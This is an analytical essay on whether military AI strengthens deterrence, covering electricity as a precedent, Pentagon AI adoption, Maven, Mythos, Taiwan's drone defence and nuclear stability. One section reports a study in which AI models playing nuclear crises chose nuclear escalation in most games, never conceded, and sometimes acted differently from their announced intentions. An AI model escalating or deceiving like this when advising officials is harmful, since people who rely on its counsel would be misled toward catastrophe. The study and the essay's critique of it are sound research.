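People at the time expected electricity to produce a war-winning weapon. One publication predicted in 1889 that engines would deliver electric shocks on the battlefield. The inventor of the Gatling gun claimed that a powerful electrical weapon would bring peace to the world, so electricity belongs on Pelopidas's list of inventions that people expected to end war.

The electric weapons never arrived, but electricity gave armed forces searchlights, telephones, radio and electric firing of guns. On the new dreadnought battleships, electrical communications and range finders let officers direct all the heavy guns from one place. Britain used radio intelligence to track German submarines. Electricity also made factories more productive, and in the Second World War American industry built over 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined.

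All this took decades. American manufacturing did not electrify widely until the 1920s, about forty years after the early dynamos and light bulbs. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers feared losing authority aboard their ships. Submarines spread much faster. The US Navy introduced what most historians consider the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet of them.

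The two technologies also benefited different countries. Britain and Russia were both great powers in 1914, but their armies were at opposite extremes in electrical communications. At the Battle of Tannenberg that August, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. Germany intercepted Russian messages, learned the Russians' marching orders and captured about 100,000 men.

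Russia's armed forces had supported electrical technology by training scientists, subsidising companies and making electric mines good enough for Japan to send a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical company and imported parts such as high-voltage transformers, which it could not replace when the war cut off supplies. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

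Russia came much closer to keeping up in submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, its best classes matched foreign ones, and in 1912 it launched the world's first submarine minelayer. Russia's civilian shipbuilding was weak too, but this mattered less because a fairly small group of specialists could build and run a few dozen submarines. Electrifying an army required electricians throughout the force, and they had to come from civilian industry.

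Even the American army struggled to keep electricians. It paid an electrician-sergeant about $40 a month when a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. The army also preferred direct current for its coastal forts, but it switched to alternating current once civilian industry had settled on it and the cost of running separate power systems rose.

Ding and Dafoe conclude that general-purpose technologies affect military power broadly, slowly and through civilian industry. They expect AI to do the same, and to favour countries with many ordinary AI engineers over those with a few star researchers. Horowitz had earlier been less sure, and thought commercial AI might spread quickly to armed forces around the world and narrow the gaps between them, unless the cost of computing kept poorer countries out.

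The historical comparison is persuasive about Russia but rests on a single general-purpose technology, electricity, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge. The submarine is also an awkward contrast with electricity, because it ran underwater on electric batteries. Part of the evidence that Russia kept pace is that its newest submarines sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic while British ones sank 15, but this compares Russia with only a small detachment of the British fleet.

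### Two million users a week

The Pentagon's adoption of AI over the past year is evidence against the prediction that AI will spread slowly. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff access to commercial AI models. Two months later it had over a million users, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In September 2026, according to MeriTalk, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that "maybe 80,000" people in the department had used AI before the portal opened and that up to 2 million a week were now using it.

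The higher figure is doubtful. A day earlier, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, had said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had ever used the portal, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. A week's users can't outnumber everyone who has ever used a service, so the two officials were either counting different things or speaking imprecisely. Mazol said about 500,000 people, or one in six of the department's total, use it nearly every day. That is still a very large increase in under a year.

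Electricity never spread the way GenAI.mil has, partly because an army lighting a fort in 1890 had to buy a dynamo, lay cables and find an electrician. GenAI.mil runs on computers and networks the Pentagon already had, and commercial companies supply the models.

Ding and Dafoe might fairly reply that giving soldiers access to chatbots does not reorganise or transform an army, just as, in their view, buying a dynamo does not electrify one. There is good evidence for this reply. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports on an audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. By April 2026 the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan for responsible AI. In February the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts for the work, and the council meant to coordinate it did not meet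 from late 2024 until August 2025.

Targeting has changed faster. Stanley said that Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the 2026 war against Iran, or about 340 a day (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In the same talk, he doubted whether the department's supply chains could support fighting at that rate for months or years. Mazol added that secure computing was one of the department's biggest challenges, because it can't train models on classified data in commercial data centres.

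Ding and Dafoe suggested that if AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its gestation period could last until around the 2050s. That estimate already looks much too late for targeting, though it may not be for the rest of the armed forces. Even there, a few decades now seems a cautious guess. Their prediction of how broadly AI would affect militaries has held up better than their prediction of how quickly it would do so.

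### Could a single AI be decisive?

Some people expect AI to stop resembling a general technology like electricity once it reaches superintelligence, meaning that it far exceeds human ability in nearly all strategically important tasks. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, describes how a single superintelligent system might act as a "wonder weapon" by getting past an enemy's cyber defences, disabling its command networks and outwitting its remaining forces. The essay quotes a report that compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

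Electricity took a long time to have its full effect because people had to redesign factories around it. An AI that can write software, plan supply routes and design machines could make some of the changes needed to use it itself, in which case electricity's long delay would be a poor guide to how quickly AI will have its effects. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage forecasts in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable tasks that people do on a computer.

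A lead in such a technology might be both short and steep. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every *d* months and one country is *L* months ahead. Its advantage over its rival is then a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

If AI capability doubles every two years, a ten-month lead makes the leader about 1.3 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every three months, the same lead makes it ten times as capable. In both cases the rival reaches the leader's current level in ten months, but by then the leader may have done something irreversible.

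The ten-month lead is hypothetical, but Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* puts the best open-source models less than a year behind the frontier. A lead that short helps only with things a country can do quickly. Some parts for American weapon systems take two to five years to buy, make and deliver, according to an official quoted in MeriTalk's article on military data, so the lead could be over before they arrived. Hacking requires no such parts, so the idea of a decisive AI is most plausible there.

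James Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that even very advanced AI would not protect a country from nuclear retaliation. To disarm a well-prepared rival, the country would need a plan that worked the first time against decoys and systems with no network connection, and it could not test that plan in real conditions. If he is right, nuclear weapons limit how decisive AI could be against the countries that have them, but countries without them would have less protection.

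Superintelligence would also have to act through particular technologies. Lonergan points out that even people who expect it describe its effects on areas such as hacking, biological weapons and robotics. A single system that was far better at all of these at once could still deserve to be called a decisive capability. But that argument is about a possible future system, so it doesn't support the case for the drones and targeting software that Karp and Zamiska want to build now.

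### Where the nuclear comparison holds

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons works best if superintelligence arrives suddenly, because both would then involve a scientific breakthrough that upsets the balance of power and might threaten human survival. The Modern War Institute's essay notes that leading AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now warn about their own field, much as Oppenheimer and Einstein did. It also recommends Cold War writing on ideas such as the stability-instability paradox, because strategists have no equally rich literature on AI.

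The AI that armed forces have today differs from nuclear weapons in more ways than it resembles them. The atomic bomb's effects were obvious in August 1945, and Japan surrendered within days, while most uses of AI take time to show results. The Manhattan Project's scientists worked in isolation under government control, but private companies lead in AI and publish some of their models. Governments must also worry about whether an AI system will do what they intend, whereas with nuclear weapons they had to control only the people who handled them.

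A nuclear weapon also contains its own destructive power, so a country with a poorly run army can still destroy a city if it can deliver one warhead. The damage from AI depends on the missiles, drones or hacking tools that somebody connects to it, so AI has no fixed *C* in the condition for restraint. Jervis's explanation of the long peace also depends on destruction being inescapable, which better targeting does not guarantee.

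Nuclear technology is also easier to tell apart from ordinary industry. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon, observe that nuclear technology occupies a narrow niche with visible facilities, whereas military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. This makes it harder to control arms and to show a rival what one has, and it means nobody can count a country's AI the way they count its warheads.

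### Four cases

Much of the confusion comes from using "AI" for four different things. A *model* is a trained program, such as one that recognises vehicles in pictures. A *system* is what people build around it, including the data it receives, the tools it can use and the actions it may take. A *weapon* does the damage. A *force* is the organisation that fights, with its people, supplies and plans. An adversary deciding whether to attack has to estimate what the force can do. A better model changes that estimate only if it also improves the system, the weapon and the force.

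| Case | Model | System | Weapon | What the force also needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that finds its own target | Image recognition | Camera and guidance software | The drone | Factories, launch crews |
| Software that proposes targets | Object classifiers | Maven | Missiles and bombs | Ammunition, people to check targets |
| Model that finds software flaws | Mythos | Scanning or hacking tools | Attack code, if anyone writes it | Access to enemy networks |
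| Office assistant | Commercial chatbots | GenAI.mil | None | Paperwork worth speeding up |

A drone that closes in on its target without a human operator is a discrete weapon, because its purpose is to do harm and an enemy can count the drones in a warehouse. But a software update might allow a drone that needed an operator to fly itself. An enemy that had counted the drones still wouldn't know how many would keep flying if it jammed their radio links.

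The word "weapon" fits AI best when the AI is part of an unmanned aircraft, and a lot of military money labelled "AI" goes on these aircraft. The Pentagon's 2026 budget had its first separate line for AI and autonomy, worth $13.4 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). Of that, $9.4 billion was for unmanned aircraft and $1.2 billion for supporting AI software.

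Maven is harder to classify. It combines data from more than 150 sources, including satellites, drones and radar, and draws yellow boxes around possible targets. It then recommends an aircraft or other platform to attack each one, and a munition to use. By the usual definition it is not a weapon, because it destroys nothing on its own, but producing a list of targets with a munition assigned to each is very close to attacking them.

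Tom's Hardware also cites a US intelligence chief who said Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and a report that about 20 people using it had matched the output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. If 20 people had to check every recommendation at that maximum rate, each would have 72 seconds per target. The software has plainly changed what the force can do, and calling it a mere enabler understates that. But the force still needs munitions to strike the targets Maven recommends. Stanley said the war with Iran had shown the need for a clearer picture of the munitions in stock, according to ExecutiveGov.

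Mythos comes closest to being a decisive AI capability. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence. The official who spoke to the Associated Press was more careful, saying that Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, in a test that Anthropic ran jointly with American intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could have exploited them in that time.

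An AI model that finds software flaws can be used for defence or attack, depending on who is using it. America's civilian cyber defence agency has been running Mythos over government code to find bugs before spies do, according to Reuters' *US Cybersecurity Agency Uses Anthropic AI Model To Audit Government Software*. That use is deterrence by denial, but the NSA is reportedly using the same model for hacking, as Semafor notes, although Anthropic was offering it to selected institutions to help them build defences.

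A government does not control a model like Anthropic's Mythos the way it controls a warhead. The NSA lost access to Mythos in June 2026 during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government, according to a New York Times report cited in Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026). Other models may also have similar capabilities. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and many said they regularly used other models for security work.

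BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot You've Probably Never* reports that soldiers have praised GenAI.mil for writing memos, making slides and drafting award packages, though some doubted that it would do much more. It has since been useful for more than that. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that a team working with the 101st Airborne Division built an AI agent that cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Similar savings on many tasks may well make an army more capable, but it is hard to imagine that reducing American staff officers' paperwork would deter an enemy government from invading.

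All four cases count as military AI, but no single answer about deterrence fits them all. The office assistant may use the same underlying model as a far more dangerous system, so a company can't settle the matter by saying that it supplies only a general tool. Critics also can't settle it by calling every military use of a model a weapon.

### What the premise has to name

The claim that deterrence justifies AI is therefore too vague to assess until someone specifies the system, the adversary and the act to be deterred. Lonergan makes the related point that a government may want to deter others from developing AI, deter them from using it in a particular way, or use its own AI to deter something else, such as an invasion. Advocates like Karp mostly mean the last.

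A claim that names all three can be tested, unlike "AI will deter our adversaries." For example, someone might say that software for tracking ships, together with enough anti-ship missiles, would lower a particular neighbour's chance of successfully landing an army on a particular island. An analyst could ask whether the tracking works in bad weather, whether there are enough missiles, and whether the neighbour wants the island. In the condition for restraint, the claim is that the system lowers *p*, the neighbour's own estimate of its chance of success.

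Karp and Zamiska are more specific. They name targeting systems, drone swarms and robots, and say these should deter war between great powers. But they don't explain how any of these would deter a particular rival. Nuclear deterrence needs the same explanation, since nuclear weapons did not deter Egypt and Syria from attacking Israeli forces in 1973. But one warhead does roughly the same thing to any city, so people who talk loosely about "the bomb" at least mean the same thing.

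### AI as industrial strength

A defender of the general claim can reply that whole economies have deterred wars. Mueller argued that Stalin feared American factories, and the deterrent didn't depend on linking particular factories to particular attacks. A country with the best AI across its economy might be just as unattractive to fight, whatever systems it had built so far.

Some historical evidence supports this reply. Scharre notes that from 1830 to 1890, income per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7 per cent in Russia. Europe's share of world manufacturing grew from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 per cent in 1900. Ding and Dafoe also cite Michael Beckley's study of hundreds of battles and wars from 1898 to 1987, which found that countries with more productive economies tended to fight more effectively.

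But military strength does not necessarily bring peace. Europeans used their industrial lead to conquer, and by 1914 they occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land. That year Britain and Germany, Scharre's two examples of early success, went to war with each other. The reply also shares a weakness with Mueller's argument, which is that factories are a poor deterrent when an enemy expects to win quickly. AI might speed up mobilisation for software, but not for missiles.

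Even if the reply is right, it justifies different spending. If deterrence comes from broad AI strength, a country needs engineers, data centres, reliable electricity and factories that can switch to war production, most of which it would want in peacetime anyway. It would not need to build any particular drone swarm, or to keep its rivals from getting one.

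## Would military AI strengthen or weaken deterrence?

A weapon deters only if the other side knows about it, believes its owner will use it, and expects to be left in peace if it holds back. Nuclear weapons met the first requirement from the start, because everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Military AI is less likely to meet it, because its most important part is usually software, which is hard for rivals to see.

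### Showing the other side what one has

Satellite images can show how many drones are on an airfield but not how good their software is, and no test of that software is as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. A government can demonstrate the software in an exercise, but foreign observers have to guess how hard the targets were. Use in war is more convincing. Maven's part in the war against Iran left no doubt that it worked there, but China has far more means of disrupting it than Iran did.

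Demonstrating a cyber weapon can make it useless, because hackers often get in through a flaw that the target hasn't noticed. A government could prove that it can black out a rival's cities by briefly doing so, but the rival would then look for the flaw and fix it. If the government only announces the ability, the rival has little reason to believe it. AI may ease this problem, since a country with a model that finds new flaws within hours loses little by revealing one. But the demonstration could also prompt the rival to run a similar model over its own networks and fix the flaws it finds, which would weaken the threat.

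*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how people also tend to misjudge a new technology. They trust it too much at first and too little after some accidents, and only experience brings their expectations into line with what it can do. Either mistake can cause deterrence to fail. A government that underestimates its neighbour's drones may attack a defence that works, and one that trusts its own targeting software too much will overestimate *p*, its chance of success.

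### Making the threat believable

A government risks no pilots when it sends drones, so a threat to send them is easy to believe. But stationing drones abroad commits a government less than stationing troops there. The Western garrison in Berlin was a believable commitment because a Soviet attack would have killed its soldiers, and their governments could hardly have ignored that. A lost drone is easier to ignore. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have been disproportionate.

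In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) describe a RAND wargame about a future crisis in East Asia, with autonomous systems in wide use. They conclude that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their machines, and the speed of those machines led to unintended escalation. One game can't show how often any of this would happen, and Wong and colleagues recommend playing more scenarios.

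Giving up human control can itself make a threat more believable, because the state making it has less chance to change its mind. In 2025 the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this with survey experiments on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. In the scenario, Russia invaded Estonia and backed the invasion with a nuclear threat. Respondents tended to find the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, if Russia had automated the launch. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) cites the finding as troubling for stability in a crisis. The surveys are only modest evidence about what a cabinet would do, because respondents don't have to live with the consequences of their answers. Russia is the invader in this scenario, so if automation makes nuclear threats more credible, it can help an aggressor keep others from intervening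 as easily as it helps a defender.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that came close to an automated threat, though accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. Horowitz writes that, in most accounts, Perimeter would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff. Moscow kept the system secret during the Cold War, so it could not have deterred Washington.

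### Promising restraint at machine speed

The man with a gun in Schelling's example can't offer any assurance that he won't shoot if the gun might go off by itself. A government that lets machines decide when to fire has the same problem, because its promise of restraint is only as reliable as its control over the machines.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises the fear of "flash wars", conflicts that machines could escalate before anyone intended them to. Suppose two countries' drones patrol the same strait, each programmed to fire when an approaching aircraft seems about to attack. A sudden turn to avoid a collision could start an exchange of fire, and both sides may have lost dozens of aircraft by the time an admiral hears of it. Neither government could easily prove that it hadn't ordered the attack.

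Faster conventional war can also affect nuclear forces. Horowitz explains that leaders who fear losing a war within hours may give commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, or plan to launch as soon as sensors indicate an attack. Those sensors might rely on AI, which engineers would have to train on simulated nuclear attacks because there are too few real ones.

People would probably still watch the screens, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, but a person who trusts a machine too much is a poor check on it. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people did a monitoring task with or without a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. Those with the aid did worse, because they missed events it didn't flag and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down friendly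 aircraft after their system misidentified the planes.

Horowitz also gives reasons not to be alarmed. Armed forces want their weapons to work and dislike losing control of them, so they are slow to hand nuclear decisions to software they can't fully test. The United States declared in 2022 that it would keep a human involved in every step critical to a president's decision on nuclear use, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Software that recognised a missile launch sooner would also give leaders more time to check whether the warning was false.

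These are good reasons to doubt that any large nuclear power will soon automate a launch. They are weaker for conventional weapons, since a drone that must wait for permission may be useless against one that doesn't. Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between Washington and Moscow. It would give rivals a channel for explaining malfunctions, which is a form of assurance, though the explanation would have to arrive before the other side retaliated.

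### Making an invasion fail

AI can contribute most to deterrence by denial, and Taiwan is the leading example. China considers the island part of its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force, which would require moving tens or even hundreds of thousands of troops across 170 km of water. *Hellscape for Taiwan*, a Center for a New American Security study (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), proposes that Taiwan counter an invasion with dense layers of cheap drones.

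| Distance from Taiwan's coast | Main defences |
|---|---|
| 80 to 40 km | Long-range aerial drones, sea drones and undersea drones, which would also use up the fleet's interceptor missiles |
| 40 to 5 km | Sea mines to slow landing craft and force them into narrow channels, where one-way attack drones would hit them |
| Last 5 km and the beaches | Short-range drones attacking whatever their operators can see |

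Software matters here because China would jam radio links and satellite navigation. A drone that can steer itself and recognise a landing ship would still be dangerous after losing contact with its operator.

The defence would not have to sink every ship. Pettyjohn and Campbell cite an estimate that China's navy can land about 19,000 troops in one trip, whereas the Allies landed 156,115 on the first day in Normandy. China's ships would therefore have to cross again and again. If each crossing costs the fleet a share *f* of its remaining ships before they unload, and China can't replace them, the total it can ever land is

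19,000 × (1 − *f*) / *f*

With losses of 10 per cent per crossing, China could land at most 171,000 troops. At 25 per cent the limit falls to 57,000, and at 50 per cent to 19,000. China also plans to use civilian ships, which would raise these limits, but they would still fall steeply as losses rose. A Chinese planner who expected losses near 50 per cent would have good reason to advise against invading.

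A defence like this is also easier than most to combine with assurance. A drone that can fly only a few kilometres can sink a landing craft but can't reach a Chinese city, so buying ten thousand of them lowers Beijing's *p* without giving it much new reason to fear an attack. This is less true of long-range drones. Beijing's *S*, the value it places on leaving things as they are, also depends on politics. If a stronger defence encouraged Taiwan to declare independence, *S* might fall enough to outweigh the fall in *p*.

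Wes Hutto, in Modern War Institute's *Hellscape Defense in Taiwan*, calls the plan "creative and brilliant" as a military operation but expects it to fail for political reasons. Taiwan's armed forces prefer conventional equipment such as fighters, partly because these mark Taiwan as a sovereign state. They have several hundred fighters but fewer than 50 of the larger long-endurance drones. Taiwan's two main parties don't agree on whether China is a real threat, and many citizens remember martial law and may not want to live in an armed camp. Hutto concludes that Taiwan will still need a clear American commitment.

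Taiwan's government proposed a special defence budget of about US$40 billion for 2026 to 2033, which would buy more than 200,000 aerial drones and over 1,000 sea drones, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. think tank calls for 'hellscape' drone strategy for Taiwan*. But Pettyjohn and Campbell warn that drones won't provide a defence without doctrine and demanding training. Taiwan also has to build them without Chinese parts, which makes them expensive.

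China can adapt too. Chinese military analysts quoted by Wang in the South China Morning Post in 2024 said China could answer American drones with larger swarms using advanced AI. China could also bombard or blockade Taiwan. Pettyjohn and Campbell consider invasion the only option that would assure China of control, so preventing it would be a great achievement even if the other dangers remained.

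### What became of Replicator

The United States tried to build a similar deterrent. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of drones cheap enough to lose, within 18 to 24 months. According to a VOA editorial, she wanted China's leaders to wake up every day, consider the risks of aggression and conclude that "Today is not the day". In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said he would turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape".

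Paparo's plan was less ambitious than the Taiwanese version. He expected drones to make Chinese forces miserable for a month, buying time for everything else. Greggo (2024), in *Does the Hellscape strategy undermine U.S. strategic ambiguity regarding Taiwan?*, called the plan a shaky attempt at deterrence. Pettyjohn and Campbell point out that American troops outside Taiwan would need longer-range drones, which cost more, so they would have fewer of them.

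Replicator missed its target. By its August 2025 deadline it had delivered hundreds of drones, with thousands more on order, according to current and former officials in DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). The Wall Street Journal's reporting, summarised by Responsible Statecraft, attributes some of the shortfall to systems that were unreliable, or too expensive or slow to make in quantity, and to others that were unfinished or only an idea when the Pentagon chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could direct large numbers of different drones in an attack. This software was the part of the programme that most needed AI, and without it the drones could not operate as a swarm.

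The programme was also an odd deterrent because the Pentagon hid so much of it. The exact number of drones is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025), and some members of Congress complained that they could not find out what the programme was buying. Secrecy may have left Beijing uncertain, and it certainly made countermeasures harder. But for Chinese leaders to think about these drones every morning, as Hicks wanted, they needed some reason to believe the drones existed.

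The Pentagon handed Replicator to a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* reports a request of $53.6 billion for fiscal year 2027, about 237 times the group's $225.9 million for the year before. In October 2026 the Pentagon announced that it was folding the group into a task force under Special Operations Command. Congress had still not approved the requested money, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*.

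The task force is meant to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command, which the Pentagon hopes to establish by 1 October 2027 if Congress passes the necessary law. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, in announcing the plan, said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system built to adapt, and "not that one type of drone wins wars". If he is right, a stockpile bought in one year is a poor deterrent five years later, and a rival would have to judge how fast American factories and programmers can change a design, which is even harder to see from a satellite.

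### What drones have prevented in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the main evidence that cheap drones can frustrate a stronger attacker. Ukrainian sea drones have sunk large Russian warships, and *Towards a Layered Denial Strategy* (2026) credits the drones with disrupting Russia's blockade. On land, Pettyjohn and Campbell write, drones over the front have made attacking extremely difficult and caused attackers heavy losses.

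All of this is evidence about resisting an attack. Ukraine built most of its drone force after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, so we can't tell from the invasion whether such a force would have deterred Russia. Moscow expected a quick victory, so its estimate of *p* was much too high, and it had misjudged Ukraine's soldiers and politics as well as its equipment. No one knows whether a few thousand visible drones would have corrected those mistakes.

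Moscow kept attacking in the later years of the war, after it had seen what drones could do. But those years test compellence, which means getting a government to stop a war. Compellence is harder than deterrence because the government has to give up something for which it has already sacrificed lives and prestige. A leader who has not yet invaded is freer to decide against invading.

The war in Ukraine undermines the common claim that denying an enemy a quick victory is enough to deter it. Hutto notes that doing so there led to more than four years of attrition. Mueller thought the prospect of a long war of attrition had kept the superpowers from fighting each other, and it may well restrain Beijing. But a government that cares enough about a territory may accept a long war, as Russia has.

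Drones also suit surprise attacks. Ukraine and Israel have launched them from hiding places deep inside enemy territory. Advances that lower *p* for an army crossing a strait may raise it for a raid on parked aircraft. A country that keeps its air force on a few large bases would then have a new reason to strike first in a crisis.

### Nuclear crises played by AI models

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran a more elaborate simulation than RAND's, with AI models instead of human players. He used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all of which have since been replaced by newer models. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

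The models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move and announced an intention. It then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing its opponent's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention. Each nuclear move had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally being more severe than the model intended. The opponent saw the result but did not know it was an accident.

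In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear moves, which included alerts and threats as well as attacks. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of accidents and once because Gemini chose it.

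GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, usually showing restraint while its opponents advanced. When the scenario set a deadline, it won six of eight games and was far more likely to use nuclear weapons. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack just before time ran out.

These results are alarming, but the game's rules explain some of them. On each turn, territory shifted towards whichever side had escalated further, and a big enough lead won the game, so a model that made a concession would normally lose ground. In some scenarios, the aggressor was also told that its opportunity might not come again. Real leaders have other ways to gain and much more to lose. Payne replies that the setting can't have dictated the outcome because the models behaved so differently in it, and GPT-5.2 did play 40 turns against itself without either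 side using a nuclear weapon. His reply is fair, but it doesn't show that the general level of violence would stay as high if the scoring changed.

The 25 per cent figure is also weak evidence about deterrence. It mostly measures compellence, because the crises had already begun and the threat often aimed to make an opponent retreat. Like Huth and Russett's set of crises, it leaves out any conflict that a threat prevented from starting. These games could not include such conflicts, because every game opened with a crisis.

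A simulation can show that an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is in a real crisis, because the designers choose the scenarios and the players' own cities are not at risk. RAND's players escalated when nobody wanted to, which shows that even careful people can fail to avoid it. AI models are an even more doubtful stand-in for governments, since they learned from text that includes a great deal of Cold War strategy and they have no families or voters. Payne cites an earlier comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts playing the same US–China crisis.

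Payne's experiment is better evidence about the models themselves, which matters if officials start asking them for advice. A defence ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended exercises would have thought it too cautious, without seeing how it behaves under the deadlines that many real crises impose.

### Finding submarines and missile launchers

AI could do the most harm to deterrence by making nuclear forces easier to find. A second-strike capability depends on hiding submarines in the ocean and moving missile trucks between forests, tunnels and sheds. Horowitz describes how drones could watch those trucks for long periods while software combined the drones' images with other intelligence. A country could also place sensors in narrow passages that submarines must use, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and use AI to detect faint traces of a submarine.

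An attacker would need an extremely high success rate. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even at 99 per cent, the attacker would more likely than not face retaliation. But the table may overstate the defender's chance of retaliating, because one communications failure could disable many of its launchers at once.

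Horowitz points out that after finding the launchers, the attacker must also track them all at the same time, pass on their positions and hit them before they move. Tracking submarines is harder still, because underwater drones have to be quiet, run for months on limited power and report through water, which carries radio badly. These are problems of batteries and physics, so better software alone won't solve them.

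Another objection, from RAND researcher Edward Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, is that AI can help the side that hides. An army could use AI to work out what enemy sensors look for and then supply fakes. ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a RAND report that calls such systems "fog of war machines". They would manage swarms of autonomous decoys the way other battle software manages weapons.

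Decoys can protect a country's launchers, but they help much less if the attacker's software can usually tell the two apart. Suppose the country with 100 launchers adds 900 convincing decoys. An attacker who can't distinguish them and fires 500 warheads, each at a different object, would expect to miss 50 real launchers even if every warhead worked. But if the attacker's software correctly identifies nine out of ten launchers and nine out of ten decoys, it will pick out 90 real launchers and mistake 90 decoys for real ones. The attacker would then need only 180 warheads to destroy all but ten launchers.

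Neither side can be sure who is winning this contest. Geist argues convincingly that an attacker can't know whether it has seen through every decoy until it attacks, which is a powerful reason not to attack. But the defender can't be sure that its decoys work either, and a frightened defender may be dangerous even if its forces are safe.

Horowitz mainly argues that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate, the less reason it has to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces. The United States is confident and has shown little enthusiasm for automating its nuclear forces. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan have more reason to automate, because they might doubt that their leaders or weapons would survive a first strike. Russia has announced a nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed bombers.

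Horowitz acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to test this argument. If it is right, a country that uses AI to hunt its rival's submarines gives that rival a reason to automate its own launch decisions. The first country would then be less safe, even if it never found a submarine. Governments that want AI for deterrence would do better to avoid threatening a rival's second-strike forces and to state publicly that they will not threaten them.

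### Threatening to sabotage superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang applied deterrence to the building of AI itself. They expect that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because the winner might be able to dominate everyone else. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

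Sabotage could start with cyberattacks on a data centre and, if those failed, escalate to missile strikes on it or its power supply. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the idea against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that frontier AI projects are easy targets because their security is often poor and they need enormous data centres that are hard to put underground. They also want states to discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage, to escalate in steps, and to let each other verify what they are building.

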